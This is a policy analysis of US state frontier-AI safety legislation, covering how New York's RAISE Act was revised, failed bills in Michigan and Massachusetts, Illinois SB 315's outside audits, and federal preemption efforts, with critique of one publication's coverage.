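The narrower incident trigger would matter if, for example, thieves stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt. The June bill would have required the developer to report the theft if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. SB 53's definition, which the governor's proposal and the final law both use, would not require a report. Lapowsky wrote that the new language required disclosure only after harm had occurred. This is nearly right, but Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) point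 out in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* that some deceptive behaviour by a model also counts.

Lapowsky's sources overstated the importance of the lost distillation clause. Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one or its outputs, which gives it similar abilities at lower cost. Legislators wanted to reach companies such as China's DeepSeek, which had reportedly trained models this way, and one source complained that Hochul's draft "just let China off the hook". But the June bill placed its duties only on large developers, and a company that distilled models still had to spend more than $100 million in total to count as one. At $6 million a model, it would have had to train seventeen models to pass that threshold. The clause would have covered distilled models from a company that was already spending heavily, but not from a newcomer that spent little.

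### A developer with no revenue

The change from spending to revenue made the biggest difference to companies that build powerful models before they sell anything. For example, the June bill would have counted a start-up with no revenue and no rich parent company as a large developer if it spent $120 million on the final training run of a single model, using more than 10²⁶ operations. The start-up would have had to publish and follow a safety framework, and could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. It would have faced fines of up to $10 million for a first violation.

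Under the final law, the start-up is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a short report when it releases the model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses, and must report safety incidents within 72 hours. It does not need a safety framework and, as in California, it faces no fine if it ignores its remaining duties. Transformer named Safe Superintelligence, run by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, as a likely real example. Whether the June bill would have covered the company depends on how it spent its money. If the start-up had instead spent its $120 million on a $70 million final run and $50 million of experiments, the June bill would not have covered it either.

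The revenue test is broader in one respect, because the final law has no minimum training cost. A company with $1 billion in revenue that trains a model above the computing threshold for $60 million is a large developer under the final law, but the June bill would not have counted that model as a frontier model. Such cases will become more common as computing power gets cheaper.

### The compromise and the veto comparison

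Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, a week after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote that she gave no public explanation for moving towards SB 53, but her approval memo did contain a short one. She objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection resembles Clark's complaint about the definitions and could justify rewriting them, but it does not explain why the maximum fines had to fall by 90% or why revenue was a better measure than spending.

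The sponsors had won some things back in the final week. Developers again had to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. Hochul's draft had given them 15 days and required a report only once an incident had definitely happened. Safety frameworks had to describe "in detail" how a company "handles" each risk, while SB 53 uses the word "approaches". Gounardes told City & State that New York now had "the strongest law in the country". Tech:NYC (2025) called the alignment with California a positive step towards reducing the patchwork of state rules.

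The Senate passed the second bill on 28 January 2026, the Assembly passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, ninety days after it became law, so the version Hochul had refused to accept seems to have been formally in force for eight days. The amendments moved the effective date to 1 January 2027, so nobody has yet had to comply with the final law.

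One of Lapowsky's sources had seen little difference between "signing this bill and a veto", because the leading developers already had to obey SB 53 in California and a copy in New York would mainly let a second attorney general punish them. That was a fair description of Hochul's proposal. Transformer's weekly briefing of 12 December, *We’re in the dumbest timeline*, had gone further in its subtitle, "Hochul guts the RAISE Act", while the two sides were still negotiating.

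The final law adds more than the source feared, though most of the additions are modest. The 72-hour deadline requires faster reports, but only for a narrow class of events. The maximum penalty for repeat violations is $3 million, three times California's and a tenth of what the legislature passed. The final law also drops the June bill's provision that expressly let the attorney general seek a court order against a company.

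The most significant addition is a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Under the New York State Senate's amended text, large developers must register with the office, disclose their main owners and fund its running costs. The office can also write regulations, and may consider requiring more information from developers, including what they learn after an incident. New York can therefore ask developers for more information without passing another law. California's agencies can recommend changes to SB 53's definitions, but the legislature has to make them. The New York office's power covers reporting and publication, so bringing back the release ban would almost certainly take a new act.

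## Michigan, Illinois and Massachusetts: the bills that did not pass in 2025

Legislators in Michigan, Illinois and Massachusetts also introduced frontier AI bills in 2025, but none became law. All three bills called for a yearly check by an outside body, a requirement that California and New York dropped before passing their own bills.

| Bill | Sponsor | Progress in 2025 | Position at the end of 2025 |
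|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan HB 4668 | Rep. Sarah Lightner, Republican | Introduced 24 June; committee reported it favourably 11 September; referred again 18 September | Passed by neither chamber |
| Illinois HB 3506 | Rep. Daniel Didech, Democrat | Filed 7 February; committee approved it 7–4 on 20 March; returned to Rules Committee 11 April | House Rules Committee |
| Massachusetts S.37, later S.2630 | Sen. Barry Finegold, Democrat | Filed 17 January; hearing set for 11 September; committee reported a new draft 16 October | Senate Ways and Means Committee |

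The Michigan dates come from a bill tracker, LegiPlex's *Michigan 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills*. The other dates come from the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3506* (2025) and the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025).

### Michigan and Illinois

Lightner's bill, the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025), applied to companies that had spent at least $100 million in the past year on computing power for foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data) and at least $5 million on a single model. MIRS's *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI* incorrectly reported that either sum would be enough, which would have covered many small firms.

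These companies would have had to publish and follow a safety framework, report on their models' risks every 90 days and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would have checked whether the company had followed its framework and listed any passage too unclear to check. Such a list would have been useful in the 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which depended on ambiguous wording in OpenAI's framework. The attorney general could have sought up to $1 million per violation, or a court order against a company whose activities posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

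The whistleblower section of Michigan's bill covered contractors and unpaid advisers as well as staff, but gave them limited help. A worker would have had only 90 days to sue, and would have had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that they had been about to report a risk to the authorities. SB 53 holds the company to that standard of proof instead. The maximum fine for retaliation was $500, though a court could also have awarded damages and reinstated the worker.

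Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) reported in July that the bill had support from both parties. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, opposed it. In *AI bills in Michigan House follow heavy handed and punitive regulatory approach*, the Center predicted that the bill and a companion measure creating new AI crimes would drive development out of the state, probably to Asia. But the bill's definition of a large developer did not depend on where a company was based, so a company that left might still have been covered.

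Didech's bill in Illinois imposed the same main duties as Michigan's and shared some of its wording, including the phrase "reputable third-party auditor", which suggests that both bills drew on the same template. He amended it in committee to cover only large developers. The Illinois Chamber of Commerce still opposed it, arguing that it would be hard to comply with and could put trade secrets at risk. The bill reached its second reading in the House but missed a deadline and went back to the Rules Committee without a final vote.

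### Massachusetts

Finegold's original bill was nearly a copy of SB 1047. It kept the same training thresholds, shutdown requirement, cloud monitoring, deadline for reporting incidents and yearly outside check, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought up to 5% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 15% for later violations. Both maximums were half of SB 1047's. The bill also included a fund to support AI companies and research.

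The committee filed its new draft on 8 October, nine days after Newsom signed SB 53. In Senator Michael Moore's *Massachusetts Senate Committee Advances Five AI Regulation Bills* (2025), the committee's chair said members had backed the draft unanimously. He said it was modelled on legislation that Newsom had recently signed, almost certainly SB 53. Its main purpose, he said, was to create a permanent board called MassCompute, which would promote safe AI and write regulations with the attorney general. Massachusetts had apparently stopped using California's failed bill as its model and adopted SB 53 instead. The new draft had gone no further by March 2026.

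### What Transformer reported

Transformer's weekly briefing of 4 July 2025, *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, discussed state AI regulation at length but did not mention the Illinois and Massachusetts bills or Lightner's, which she had introduced ten days earlier. The June briefing that led on the RAISE Act did not mention the Illinois or Massachusetts bills either, and it came out before Lightner introduced hers.

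Two issues are too few to establish that Transformer ignored these bills all year, but no feature about any of them is known. SB 53 got a full feature, and the RAISE Act got an investigation, an exclusive and an opinion piece by its sponsor. The imbalance is reasonable news judgement, because both of those bills had a real chance of becoming law. But readers who relied on the features would not have learned that a Republican was proposing audits in Michigan, or that Didech was already trying to pass them in Illinois.

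### Illinois tries again with SB 315

SB 315 began in January 2025 as an amendment to a law on predatory loans and had nothing to do with AI that year. The Senate replaced its entire text in May 2026 and passed it on 21 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act SB0315 including organisational requirement* (2026). Didech sponsored it in the House, which passed it unanimously on 27 May, as Schweikert reported for Capitol News Illinois. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026)).

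Most of the law follows California and New York. It uses SB 53's revenue threshold and definition of a safety incident, and New York's reporting deadline and maximum fines. The audit is the main addition. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, it works as follows:

1. Every year, a large developer hires an outside auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
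2. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.
3. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and transparency, including the duty to follow its own framework. The report must explain any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls.
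4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

The auditor does not judge whether the framework is good enough. A company that promises to test each model for one week, and does so, can pass the audit even if a week is far too short. The law also gives the state no express right to see the full report, whereas the Michigan and Massachusetts bills would have let the attorney general inspect an unredacted copy. Illinois auditors, unlike Michigan's, have no specific duty to point out vague wording.

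The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register with the state and help pay for the law's administration from that year. The audits start a year later, and the duty to write and publish a safety framework also begins in 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* described only the audits as an exception to the 2027 start.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315. OpenAI had asked Newsom in 2025 to let companies satisfy California's rules by other means, but by May 2026 it was promoting what it called "reverse federalism", in which matching state laws become the basis of a national standard. The American Innovators Network and other tech trade groups opposed the bill. An arm of the Leading the Future super PAC expressed support only after it had passed.

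The companies' support probably helped turn a 7–4 committee split in 2025 into a unanimous House vote. The laws in California and New York probably helped too, since by then they already required most of what SB 315 would require of developers.

### Hashim's backfire argument

Two days after the House vote, Hashim argued in Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that opponents of AI regulation had themselves to blame for the result. For a year, he wrote, they had disrupted executive orders, pursued sweeping preemption and stalled a federal framework. With no federal law, states were free to pass stronger ones, and Illinois had just passed the strictest yet.

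Each new state law increased the concessions needed for a federal deal, because safety campaigners would not trade the law for something weaker. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which backed all three state laws, told Hashim that campaigners "have a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books". Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was then offering mandatory transparency in exchange for a moratorium on state AI laws. Hashim thought SB 315 had made that offer untenable and that any federal deal would now need audits. He concluded that the opponents might have turned down the best deal they would ever get.

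Illinois politicians presented the law as a response to federal inaction. Before signing it, Pritzker said Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass something similar, according to the Daily Herald. The states also acted despite pressure from the White House. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some of the states' broadband funding. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

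The December order also exposes a weakness in the argument. Like the failed 2025 moratorium, it was meant to restrain the states, and SB 315 might not exist if either had worked. The opponents' mistake may therefore have been demanding too much preemption, more than blocking federal rules. Hashim made a similar point in Transformer's 4 July briefing, betting that a moratorium limited to rules on extreme risks would have passed. If he was right, the opponents missed a deal that would have required few concessions. But he admitted misjudging that week's moratorium vote, and nobody put the narrower version to a vote.

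### Obernolte's new offer

Hashim's prediction about audits came true within a week. On 4 June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, licensed auditors would judge both whether a company followed its own framework and whether its precautions were adequate. In Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim called this section stronger than SB 315. The draft did not require companies to follow the auditors' advice, though an aide to Trahan told him that the final bill would.

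Illinois is unlikely to be the reason the draft included audits. The draft ran to 269 pages and followed months of negotiation, and it came out only eight days after the Illinois House vote. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Trahan wrote that she was moved by the hacking ability of Mythos, an Anthropic model announced that spring. SB 315 may have made the audits harder to remove later, but the more capable models better explain why they were included.

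The draft would also have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but left states free to regulate their deployment. Several AI safety groups opposed it, which fits Hashim's view that campaigners had become harder to satisfy. But their reasons went beyond frontier safety, as critics feared the clause could also override some child safety laws. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a win before the midterm elections, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too.

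Greater demands can therefore prevent a deal, and some opponents of regulation may prefer that. They would still face the state laws, but Hashim himself described SB 315 as "not a particularly burdensome bill". The backfire has done the industry little harm so far, but that would change if states went on to require safety standards or outside tests of the models themselves, both of which campaigners were already discussing.

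On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan offered the FRONTIER Act, which contains only the part of their draft about frontier models. Its requirements would include independent audits and incident reports, under uniform national standards meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Hashim had recommended a similar trade in *A deal not worth making*: federal rules on frontier safety in return for preemption on those issues alone. Other members of Congress proposed going further that month, with mandatory tests before release and a required means of shutting down the most powerful systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

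In mid-September, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) described dozens of AI bills before Congress. No federal law overriding the state acts appears to have passed by early December. Illinois has tried to protect its audits by accepting compliance with federal rules in place of its own only if those rules require equivalent audits. That condition would not bind Congress, which can override state law on any terms it likes. If Congress passed a three-year block in 2027 like the one in the June draft, and it covered audits, Illinois could not enforce its audit requirement until 2030.
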